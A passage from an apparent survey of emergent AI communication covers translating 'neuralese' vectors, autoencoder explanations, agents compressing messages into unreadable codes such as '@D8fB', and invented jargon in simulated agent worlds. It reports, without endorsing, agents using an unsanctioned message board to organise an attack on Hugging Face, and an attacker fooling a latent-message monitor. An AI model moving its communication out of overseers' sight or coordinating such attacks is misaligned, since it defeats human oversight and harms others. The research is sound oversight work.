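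Freeborn accepts the diagnosis but thinks the problem is in the receivers, which learn only from whole messages. He proposes two alternative receivers. One, the "minimalist" receiver, has an urn for each word. After a success with "red dress", it adds a red-dress ball to the "red" urn and another to the "dress" urn.

This runs into trouble if the receiver just pools the two urns and draws a ball. Half of the balls in the "red" urn are for the red dress and half for the red suit, and half of those in the "dress" urn are for the red dress and half for the blue one. It would choose correctly only half of the time. The receiver therefore has to exaggerate differences, for which Freeborn uses a softmax function:

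$$p(a) = \frac{e^{x_a/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{x_b/T}}$$

Here $x_a$ is the share of balls for outfit $a$, and a lower temperature $T$ makes the receiver more likely to pick the outfit with the largest share. With shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 and a temperature of 0.05, the receiver picks the red dress about 99% of the time. In Freeborn's simulation, this receiver lost almost exactly half a bit of information when a word was replaced.

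The "generalist" receiver keeps track of both single words and whole messages. Its loss depends on how it treats new words. If it treats an unknown word as independent of the others, it loses half a bit. If it treats any message with an unknown word as completely new, it loses a full bit, like the receiver that never learned the parts. So a large loss doesn't prove that a receiver has only memorised wholes, since it may have learned the parts but not use them when a word is unfamiliar. A small loss is better evidence that a receiver has learned the parts than a large loss is that it hasn't.

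Freeborn accepts that these receivers also choose based on the whole message in the end, but his criterion is whether they can still act on part of a message when the rest is lost. He suggests that neural networks may do this well because they process each symbol separately instead of looking up whole messages.

Chaabouni and colleagues' shuffled messages come close to testing this, although replacing symbols with misleading ones is harsher than replacing them with unknown ones. The receiver of the first code passes, since it still got 89% of the values of one property right with only position 3 intact. The receiver of the second code never got more than 8% right from a single intact position. Yet it decoded over 99% of new combinations correctly, so it can't have been looking up memorised messages either. It must have learned something that carries over between messages and that no single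 symbol expresses.

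## Can the messages be translated into human language?

A whole message may be equivalent to something in English even if no part of it means anything by itself. Translation looks for that equivalent, and it also suits messages made of continuous numbers, which have no symbols to count or substitute. But translation software normally learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and no such pairs exist for a code that two networks developed between themselves.

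### Matching beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) coined the word "neuralese" for the message vectors that networks learn to exchange. They proposed treating a vector and an English phrase as equivalent if a listener would form the same belief about the situation from either one. In one of their examples, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. A good translation of the cars' messages would show whether they avoid a crash by reporting their exact positions at every step or by announcing only when they enter and leave the intersection.

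Write $x_a$ for what the sender observes, $x_b$ for what the receiver observes and $z$ for the message. The belief that $z$ induces is the probability of each possible $x_a$, given the message and the receiver's own observation:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_b \mid x_a)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\,p(x_b \mid x'_a)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with every $x_a$ equally likely beforehand. The analyst calculates the distribution from how often the sender uses $z$ in each situation. Andreas and colleagues point out that neither people nor networks generally compute it explicitly, so the method doesn't presuppose a mind. A smoke alarm induces a belief in this sense, and so do the signals in Skyrms's urn model.

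The distance between two messages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs, averaged over the situations in which both are likely:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\big\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big)\;\big|\; z, z'\,\big]$$

The translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest distance from it.

Suppose a car is equally likely to be near the intersection or far from it, and the receiver sees nothing that indicates which. The network sends a certain vector 80% of the time when the car is near and 20% of the time when it is far, so a receiver that gets this vector should believe there is an 80% chance that the car is near. Human drivers in the same game use three phrases.

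| Phrase | Use when near | Use when far | Belief in "near" | Distance from the vector | Use where the vector occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "at corner" | 36% | 4% | 90% | 0.04 | 30% |
| "ok" | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.19 | 60% |
| "still far" | 4% | 36% | 10% | 1.36 | 10% |

For "at corner", the distance is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.04$, the smallest of the three. A conventional translation method would pick "ok", the phrase people use most often in the situations where the vector occurs, even though it gives no information about where the car is.

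Another option would be to match messages by the actions they lead to. Andreas and colleagues use an example with three shapes to explain why they rejected this. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", which refer to the number of sides. "Many" covers the large hexagon and a small shape, while "few" covers one large shape. The receiver has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target. If the target is the hexagon, "few" guarantees that the receiver pulls the right lever even though the word is false, while the true word, "many", leaves the receiver guessing. Andreas and colleagues matched messages by beliefs instead because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

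They also proved that matching beliefs limits the loss in performance. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the distance is at most $D$, a receiver that chooses the best action for its belief loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ by receiving the translation instead of the original vector. For "at corner" this allows a loss of up to 0.30, although a receiver that only had to guess the likelier state would lose nothing, since the vector and the phrase both make "near" the likelier state. For the hexagon, the distance to "many" is $\ln 2$ and the limit is 1.18, which exceeds the whole range of rewards. The proof therefore guarantees nothing in the case where beliefs and actions diverge.

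### Results in three games

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on naming colours, describing photographs of birds and playing the driving game. For the driving game, they recorded close to 400 games between human players. In each test, the receiver got a translated message and had to say which of two situations the sender had been in, so guessing would score 50%.

| Sender and receiver | Colours | Birds | Driving |
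|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, own code | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| English to simulated human | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated human, conventional translation | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to simulated human, belief matching | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| English to agent, conventional translation | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| English to agent, belief matching | 73% | 60% | 61% |

Belief matching scored highest in every comparison. With colours, the simulated human did slightly better on translated neuralese than on real English, which suggests that the agents had found a better way of describing colours and that the translation preserved it. Driving was much harder, and the score of 57% was only a little above guessing. An operator who relied on these translations would often be wrong about where a car was.

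The human receiver was a statistical model that agreed with real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games. The translations came from a fixed list, such as the 50 most common two-word phrases in the bird descriptions. The method returns the nearest phrase on the list even when none is close, so a translation should include its distance from the original message.

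### Learning from unpaired text

Belief matching needs people's descriptions of the situations the agents face. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) gave a translation system a set of agent messages and a set of English captions, without indicating which messages went with which captions. But the captions described photographs from the dataset the agents had used, so both sets covered the same subject matter.

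The researchers started with a network trained on English and continued its training on the agents' messages. They then had it translate captions into the agents' code and back, and adjusted it to bring the result closer to the original caption. They did the same with messages, and trained the network to repair sentences with shuffled or missing words. This method can work only if the captions and messages have a similar structure, so that, for instance, common scenes in the captions correspond to common patterns in the messages.

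The agents played a referential game with ten photographs, using messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The game had four versions, which differed in how the experimenters chose the nine wrong photographs.

| Version | Wrong photographs | Agents' accuracy | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | Each from a different category, none from the target's | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
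| Category | All from the target's category, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random | Any | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory | All from the same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | – | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU scores a translation out of 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference text. Levy and colleagues compared each translation with five human captions and kept the best score. The CLIP score comes from a separate model that measures how well a text fits an image, and real captions scored 0.29. On this measure, the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and real captions. To check the translation system, they also ran it on Chinese captions. Its BLEU score was 5.65, lower than for any of the trained agents' codes, possibly because it had far fewer Chinese captions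 to learn from.

They conclude that more semantic diversity makes a code easier to translate. The Inter-category result supports this, because the agents can often win that game by conveying the target's category, which captions also tend to mention. The rest of the ranking fits less well, since the Category game had the least varied photographs but its messages had a higher BLEU score than those from the Random game. With three codes per version, that difference is about the size of the statistical error. It is reasonable to say that the Inter-category version stood out, but not that translation steadily improves with variety.

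In the Category game, the scores also don't show whether a caption translates the message or only describes the photograph. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents choosing between ten giraffes use features such as angle, background and object size. If so, a caption about a giraffe could describe the photograph correctly and still be a bad translation. One message in this game, which repeats a single symbol, was translated as "A man riding a skateboard down a street". The symbol may well go with skateboarders, but the message is unlikely to specify a street as well. The human caption mentions a pavilion. The messages in this game had an entropy of 6.78, enough to distinguish about 110 equally common cases if the unit is bits, or 880 if it is natural-logarithm units. The dataset has 117,000 photographs, so most of the detail in a full caption can't come from the message.

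Sometimes the added detail is wrong. For a photograph of a table with a laptop and a monitor, the translation ended with "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues think the system fills out its sentences because it has learned how long captions usually are. Codes from different training runs did well on different photographs, so a translator for one pair of agents probably won't work for another.

### Reading vectors between language models

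Language-model agents can exchange internal states instead of words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent sends another its last-layer hidden states, the vectors a model computes just before it produces each piece of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that one such vector can hold about 40,000 bits, compared with about 15 for a piece of text. Agents may use very little of that capacity, but translating their messages into English could still leave out a great deal.

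Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a small network to read the stored internal states that one copy of the model Qwen3-4B passes to another. The network answers set questions by choosing from a list, rather than writing a translation. For example, it picks which of several values was in the sender's private records. The researchers made up the records, so they knew the right answers. The reader identified private values 99.3% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a reader given the question but no message. Its accuracy was 99.9% when given only the part of the message that came from the relevant record, and 2.5% when given only the rest. This is good evidence that its answers came from the message. The receiver also used these facts, since changing one of them shifted the probability of its target answer by 13.8 percentage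 points.

Wang and colleagues then compared what the reader extracted from a message with what the sender had said publicly. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the comparison caught 93.1% of the messages they had swapped for ones with a different private fact. It did badly against deliberate attacks. In about 70% of cases, an attacker with full access to the system could alter a message by 1% of its size and make the receiver give a wrong answer the attacker had chosen, without the reader detecting the change. The reader works from a compressed version of the message, so it can't detect changes that the compression removes.

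Free-text translation is more advanced for activity inside a single model, which is a closely related problem when agents send each other internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, the tool that Denamganaï studied. The vectors that the autoencoders rebuilt from English descriptions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, but the descriptions often contained invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

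The descriptions can also leave things out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that had been given a secret word. For several of them, the standard tool found the word more reliably from an early layer of the network than from the later layer it had been trained to read.

### More than one translation may fit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers of a language say or would say and still disagree, with no further fact to make one of them right. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate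 "same", and could adjust that translation to suit either reading.

Belief matching can't distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because the two phrases are true in exactly the same situations and so induce the same belief. This matters little to an operator, who would make the same predictions from either phrase. A more serious problem arises when two translations fit the evidence so far but differ in new situations, like "bird" and "sky" in the earlier example. More varied evidence can solve that problem, so it is not indeterminacy in Quine's sense.

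Unsupervised translation is especially prone to such mistakes because nothing in its training connects the words to the photographs. If zebras and elephants appear in similar captions, the system has little basis for telling the two words apart. One Chinese caption described two zebras strolling across a grassland, and the system translated it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". Anyone who reads Chinese can see the mistake, but if the message were in an emergent code, the English would look just as convincing and nobody could check it against the original.

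Reconstruction scores have the same weakness. Denamganaï's proof about swapped words shows that a perfect score is compatible with false descriptions. Zhang and Turner came close to this in practice, in an experiment Denamganaï cites, by starting an autoencoder from implausible descriptions and training it in the usual way. Its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation, against 70% for the standard version, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard version.

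### Acting on a translation

If a translation is right, using it in place of the original message should have the same effect. Andreas and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded human drives and giving an agent driver the human's messages translated into neuralese. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with conventional translation and 1.35 with translations chosen at random. Agents finished 67% of games with either of the first two methods and 64% with random translations, so most of their success in finishing didn't depend on the translation.

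Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a translation to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its internal activity included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. About half the time, the couplet then ended in a way that matched the edit, usually with "mouse" or "house".

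This could have happened just because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely, so they also tried an edit that didn't contain the expected answer. They asked the model for an odd number, with a hidden instruction that even numbers would be rewarded, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did.

A translation can pass this kind of test and still be useless to a human reader. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word vector that made a model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model what the word meant. The model offered "lack" as a synonym, according to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Asking for "a lack answer" made its replies much shorter, but no English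 speaker would have guessed that from the word. The hexagon example is worse, because the false translation "few" would pass a test of actions perfectly and the true one would fail half the time.

### Translating back

An analyst can also translate the English back into a message and check whether the receiver responds as it did to the original. Levy and colleagues suggest this test for their agents but leave it to future work. It is a good way to detect lost information, but it can't show that the English is right, because translating back can undo a mistake made in the first translation. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up.

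They therefore altered the descriptions before translating them back. Rewording them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so the scores didn't depend much on hidden patterns in the exact wording. The test might still miss a consistent swap of meanings. A reconstructing model that had learned to read "rabbit" as "mouse" could well read the French "lapin" the same way.

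It helps to test a translation method on a code whose meaning is already known. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) does this with a model that writes its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers reconstructed the reasoning from the model's internal activity, then compared the result with the deciphered text. A method that works on a simple cipher may still fail on an emergent code, but failure on the cipher would be a clear reason to doubt it.

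### Scrambled messages

A fluent translator can do fairly well without using the message, just by producing likely sentences. Levy and colleagues' comparison with untrained agents doesn't fully rule out this possibility, since the system's output for those agents barely resembled captions. A better comparison would give the system a real message about a different photograph. The output would still be a fluent caption, so any advantage of the right message over the wrong one would have to come from what the message conveys.

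Denamganaï used this control on natural language autoencoders. A judge read a description of a model's activity and tried to pick out the true account of a conversation from a set with up to eight false ones. The judge then tried again with a description from a different conversation. If the judge scores 0.615 with the right description and 0.56 with the wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5, then more than half of its gain over guessing doesn't depend on having the right description. The right description closes only 12% of the gap between 0.56 and a perfect score.

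That was the gain for Qwen2.5-7B when the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims. For Gemma-3-12B it was about 25%. When the false accounts came from other conversations, Qwen's gains were between 58 and 74%, so the descriptions conveyed roughly what a conversation was about but little of the detail.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple probe could detect this from the model's internal activity, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

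## What changes when the agents already know a human language?

Because agents built on language models write to each other in English from the start, an overseer may wrongly assume that reading their messages is enough. The messages can shrink into codes, though anyone can see that a string like "aa" or a list of numbers needs translating. The agents can also keep using ordinary words but give them local meanings, so that a reader misunderstands a transcript without noticing anything strange.

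Training can cause agents' messages to diverge from human language. In *Neuralese in plain English*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a pair of negotiating bots that Facebook's researchers built in 2017. When the bots learned from each other, their messages diverged in this way, so the researchers kept one of them fixed. But language-model agents can also develop conventions while their weights stay the same, because an agent can reuse a term it has read in earlier messages.

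### From a sentence to five characters

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source platform for studying how such codes develop under controlled conditions. In its main scenario, SaveVeyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours has fallen dangerously ill on Earth (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026). A stranger is with the alien, called a Veyru, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. A doctor who does is on the phone. The stranger must describe the symptoms, follow the doctor's instructions and report how the patient responds. If they take too long to communicate, the patient gets worse.

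The agents therefore take turns sending and receiving, and each has information the other needs. Between rounds, they have a "postmortem" in which they can discuss how the last round went and agree on conventions for the next one.

In one experiment, an instruction shrank from a full English sentence to "@D8fB" over several rounds, according to the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026). The other agent still understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide their messages.

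Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a new code developed only with pressure to be efficient, strong models and the postmortem. The postmortem could help an interpreter as much as it helps the agents, because if the agents use it to settle their conventions in English, its transcript is the closest thing to a dictionary of the code.

Researchers can also make efficiency the goal. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, language-model agents create compact symbol systems for reasoning, and the method keeps the systems that let the agents answer correctly with less text. Nothing in either case rewards the agents for keeping their language readable to people.

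Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also report that the codes were compositional and morphologically productive, meaning that agents could form new expressions from existing parts, as English speakers formed "unfollow" from "un-" and "follow". An analyst can't tell this from a single string. "@D8fB" might stand for a whole instruction, or the "8" might be a dose and the "B" a part of the body. To find out, the analyst would need other messages that share some of these characters, and the situations in which the agents sent them.

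According to the same paper, people could not understand the codes, but how hard a code is to understand depends a lot on what the reader has already seen. A reader who has followed the exchange from the first round may have watched the sentence get shorter, whereas "@D8fB" on its own gives a reader almost nothing to go on.

Agents that joined later could learn an existing code from usage alone, and they took an active role in learning it. Weaker models could also learn a code this way, although they could not create one. This is good evidence that the codes were regular, because a newcomer has only the messages and what happens around them, while two agents that developed a code together might rely on memories of particular rounds. A person or a monitoring model overseeing the agents could perhaps learn a code in the same way, but using weaker models would not stop a code from spreading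 once a stronger one had started it.

### A new language or an encoding of English?

It is still unclear whether the agents in SaveVeyru developed a new language or a way of encoding English. In an encoding, each message stands for an English expression, and anyone with the key can recover the expression. The ROT-13 cipher is a simple example.

Compositionality doesn't show whether a protocol is new or an encoding of English, because English is compositional and an encoding can inherit its structure. Protocol 1 could have developed through trial and error, or two English speakers could have agreed to write one letter for the colour and another for the shape. The messages and all the scores would be the same in both cases. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that the codes departed from the English the models had learned to expect, but so does English text encoded in ROT-13.

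Learning from use is not decisive either, because a newcomer that already knows English might learn "@D8fB" by working out which English instruction it replaced. How agents extend the code would be better evidence. If an analyst writes a key that turns every message so far into English, and the key also works for messages about new symptoms, the code is probably an encoding. If the agents start to use a symbol for a group of symptoms that no English word covers, and combine it with other symbols in ways the key doesn't predict, the code is becoming a language. This change could be gradual, so there may be no sharp boundary between the two.

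An overseer who has the key to an encoding can read every message written in it, but with a new language the overseer would have to run grounding tests on the terms and keep running them as the agents added more terms.

### Coinages in simulated towns

Agents can become hard to follow without using any codes. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that the New York company Emergence put ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody instructed them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

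They invented many. In one world, an agent began to write "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Others adopted the phrase, and by the end they had used it nearly 5,000 times. The Emergence researchers were able to work out several other terms:

| Term | World | Local meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT-5.5 | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
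| name-first | Claude Opus 4.8 | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's own name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

The researchers could not understand other phrases, such as "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". The share of messages they could not understand rose within days to nearly 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% with DeepSeek and stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment with Qwen and Mistral. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

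These percentages measure what a particular group of readers could follow, and a short glossary might change them considerably. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent running on an Anthropic model: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Baronchelli explains that agents in one of the worlds called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the sentence probably describes a paper that went through three independent reviews and improved after each.

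Some of the messages may have been just as obscure to the agents. Baronchelli divides the difficult ones into those that were compressed, those that relied on shared metaphors and those that used technical jargon with no clear referent. A message of the last kind could be a private code or mean nothing, and human readers' failure to understand it doesn't show which. An experimenter would have to change the message and see whether the receivers behave differently.

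Emergence also ran each world only once. The gap between 55% with Gemini and under 5% with Mistral may reflect a difference between the models, or metaphors may have happened to spread among the agents in one world during its first few days. The ten agents in a world don't count as ten separate tests, because they were reading and copying one another. Downes's remark that agents adopted less jargon when they ran on different models has the same limitation, since there was only one mixed world. As Baronchelli says, the experiment shows that shared expressions of this kind can arise, but not how reliably they do.

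### "Red" for an object with no colour

Much clearer evidence of local meanings comes from a controlled experiment in the preprint *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (December 2026), which Baronchelli summarises. Each population of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen gave the objects names like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour.

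In a follow-up with 20 new populations, two agents from the same population used the same word for the same object 63% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with 16% for agents from different populations.

The objects have no features, so the first object in one population need not correspond to the first in another. The researchers therefore matched the objects between populations in whatever way produced the most agreement. Suppose there are three objects. If one population calls them "red", "green" and "blue" and another calls them "green", "blue" and "red", matching the objects by name gives 100% agreement. If the second population calls them "red", "star" and "moon", the best possible agreement is one in three. The 16% agreement is low even though this method favours agreement, so the populations did not simply share a list of favourite words and assign them in different orders.

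The ordinary meaning of "red" can't explain why agents in a population agreed on which object to call red, because none of the objects was red. Habits the agents shared as copies of the same model can't explain most of the agreement either, because agents from different populations would then have agreed about as often as agents from the same one. The large gap between 63% agreement within populations and 16% across them must come mainly from what happened within each population. The ordinary meanings may still have affected which words the agents tried, since colour words are a convenient set of contrasting labels. But a reader who knows English but not the population's history can't tell which object "red" stands for.

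*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses naming games, in which agents meet in pairs and score points if they pick the same name. Ashery and colleagues ran one with 24 language-model agents and ten possible names. Different runs settled on different names, but some names won far more often than others, even though individual agents had not favoured them. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain population size, every run settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words.

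In populations above the threshold, agents from different populations would agree on a word as often as agents from the same one, even if interaction had created the preference for it. So agreement between populations would not show that the word's ordinary meaning caused the preference. Questioning a single copy of the model might not reveal the preference either, because Flint and colleagues found that interaction can reverse individual agents' initial preference.

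### Popular words without settled meanings

The same preprint tracks newly coined names across 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local, and a few spread widely. About half of the names that became popular in Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later.

A word can spread just because agents copy what they have recently read, so even a term with 5,000 uses may not be established vocabulary. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki, such as "Sector61ScoutJan12". The names contain 4,128 pieces, like "Scout" and "Agent", only 256 of them distinct. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put it in theirs.

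A simple model reproduces this pattern. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, taking each from the last thirty names except for an occasional new piece. The model doesn't represent what the pieces mean, so the popularity of "Scout" is no evidence that agents with that name do any scouting.

Agents can also share a word while using it in varying ways. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "crustafarian", a follower of a religious movement that agents founded on Moltbook. More than 521 agents adopted the word. To study meanings across the whole site, the researchers computed a vector for each word every week, based on the words that occur near it, and measured how far the vectors moved from one week to the next. The average distance was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit. On PTT, a Taiwanese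 forum, it was 0.111 from month to month.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference in movement to human communities accumulating conventions, while agents with fixed weights keep regenerating text from what they learned in training. The evidence for the difference is better than the evidence for this explanation. Movement on Moltbook was still relatively high when they shuffled the chronological order of the text, so part of the difference probably comes from words that agents use inconsistently at any one time. The averages also cover thousands of ordinary words, and coinages like "crustafarian" may be more or less stable than those words.

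Moltbook was only eight weeks old, so its conventions might have needed more time. Lin and colleagues tested this by checking whether words that moved a lot in one week also tended to do so in the next, which they take as a sign that a community has some memory of past usage. The correlation was statistically significant in the first eight weeks of a new Reddit forum and not on Moltbook, but the forum's correlation was smaller, at 0.082 compared with about 0.17. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a human community of the same age would have had a longer memory.

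### Testing a term

The tests from earlier sections still work on language-model agents, with some changes. Instead of substituting one symbol, the experimenter replaces a term. Suppose an agent asks another to "get cold hands on the draft". The experimenter can rerun the receiver from that point, replacing "cold hands" first with "independent reviewers" and then with "chilly hands". If the receiver looks for a reviewer with the original wording and the first replacement but not the second, it is relying on the phrase's local meaning. If it looks for a reviewer in all three cases, it may be getting the idea from the rest of the conversation. If deleting the phrase makes no difference, the phrase may be merely stylistic.

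Language models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons, as the tests with reordered answer options showed. The experimenter should therefore also reword a part of the message that shouldn't matter, to see how much the behaviour changes anyway.

GlossoGen's newcomers suggest another test, which is to see what an outsider needs in order to use a term correctly. Several groups of newcomers would make the result easier to interpret:

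| What the newcomer gets | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the new message | The term can be guessed from ordinary English or the context |
| Earlier messages and what happened after them | The term can be learned from use |
| The same record with the local terms shuffled | The rest of the record is enough without the term |
| Only the analyst's definition | The definition captures what the receiver needs |

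The choice of newcomer also matters. A fresh copy of the same model may guess correctly because it has the same habits as the agents that coined the term. A different model would be a stricter test, and a person would be the best test of whether people can oversee the group.

Language-model agents often have tools, so what they do after using a term gives an analyst a third source of evidence. Baronchelli reports that agents in one simulated town used "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and shown no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. An analyst could then learn what the code meant by checking what the tool counted as a proper test. Agents in the simulated towns built 50 tools that any of them could call by name, and 29 of these were used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

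Actions also help with interpreting words that look clear. In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI evaluations shared an unsanctioned message board, and some of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used "HOLD" and "VETO" to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure. The ordinary meaning of "hold" doesn't show whether a HOLD from one agent had any authority over the others. To investigate that, an analyst would compare how often agents stopped after a HOLD with how often they stopped at similar moments without one. Even a large difference would not prove that the message had stopped them, since they might have noticed the same problem as the agent that posted it. A controlled rerun without the HOLD could settle this.

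### Asking the agents

The quickest way to form a hypothesis about a term's meaning is to ask an agent that uses it, but the answer is weak evidence because a language model can plausibly define almost any phrase. A copy of GPT-5.5 that had never been in the simulated world might well guess from scientific English that a "clean null" is a negative result from a well-run test. The experimenter should also ask outsiders like this copy, and should ask the agents in the world to define a few phrases that nobody there has used. If they define those just as confidently, their confidence about "clean null" is little evidence that their definition is right.

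Agreement among the agents on a term's definition is weak evidence that they use it the same way, because copies of one model are likely to give similar definitions whether or not they do. Agents can also work together well while using a term differently from one another, and Kondylidis and colleagues point out that most studies don't check for shared interpretations once coordination succeeds.

An agent can also sincerely define a term in good English and still be wrong about how it uses the term. Suppose an agent defines "cold read" as "independent verification", but the record shows that it accepts cold reads from people who helped write the claim. An overseer who relied on the definition would trust every claim that had passed a cold read too much.

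## What gives a signal content if nobody means anything by it?

A language-model agent can offer a definition of "cold read", even if it is wrong, but the small networks in a referential game can't define their signals, and nothing in Skyrms's urns resembles a speaker who means something. If these signals have content, so that they represent states of the world correctly or incorrectly, that content must come from something other than a speaker's intentions. Philosophers have suggested several sources, often while thinking about animal signals such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which differ for eagles, leopards and snakes.

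### Signalling without reasoning

Besides being rational, Lewis's players have common knowledge of the game, meaning that each knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, says Lewis intended the model as a reply to Quine's scepticism about meaning. It had limited influence on philosophers seeking to explain meaning in natural terms, partly because its players already have thoughts about the world. The model therefore explains how lanterns get content by assuming that the players' thoughts already have content.

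Skyrms kept the game and removed the reasoning. In the urn model, reward does the work. In the evolutionary version, reproduction or imitation does it. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, uses an equation called the replicator dynamics:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\big[W(S_i) - W(S)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $S_i$, $W(S_i)$ is that strategy's average payoff and $W(S)$ is the population's average payoff. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above average. Suppose 60% of senders hang one lantern for land and two for sea, and the rest do the reverse. Receivers who read one lantern as "land" succeed more often than those who read it as "sea", so their share grows, which favours the majority of senders. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up with one of the two perfect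 codes, although no individual has to know anything about the game.

Informative signals are harder to establish when one state is much more common than the other. Receivers can do fairly well by always choosing the act that suits the common state. Senders then gain nothing from informative signals, and the population can stay that way. A species that rarely encounters predators might never develop an alarm call, even if every member would be better off with one.

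Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, from the non-natural meaning of words. Skyrms replies that all meaning is natural. On this view, words differ from smoke because their meaning is conventional, but evolution and learning are natural processes that create conventions.

### Content as a change in probability

Skyrms defines the informational content of a signal by how much the signal changes the probability of each state of the world. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, writes the content of a signal $m$ as a list with one entry for each state:

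$$I(m) = \left\langle \log_2\frac{P(s_1 \mid m)}{P(s_1)},\; \ldots,\; \log_2\frac{P(s_n \mid m)}{P(s_n)} \right\rangle$$

Each entry is the pointwise mutual information between the signal and a state, the same quantity that analysts use to link symbols with objects.

Suppose a predator is present 10% of the time. A sender gives the alarm in 90% of those cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. In 1,000 typical moments, this happens:

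| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No predator | 90 | 810 | 900 |

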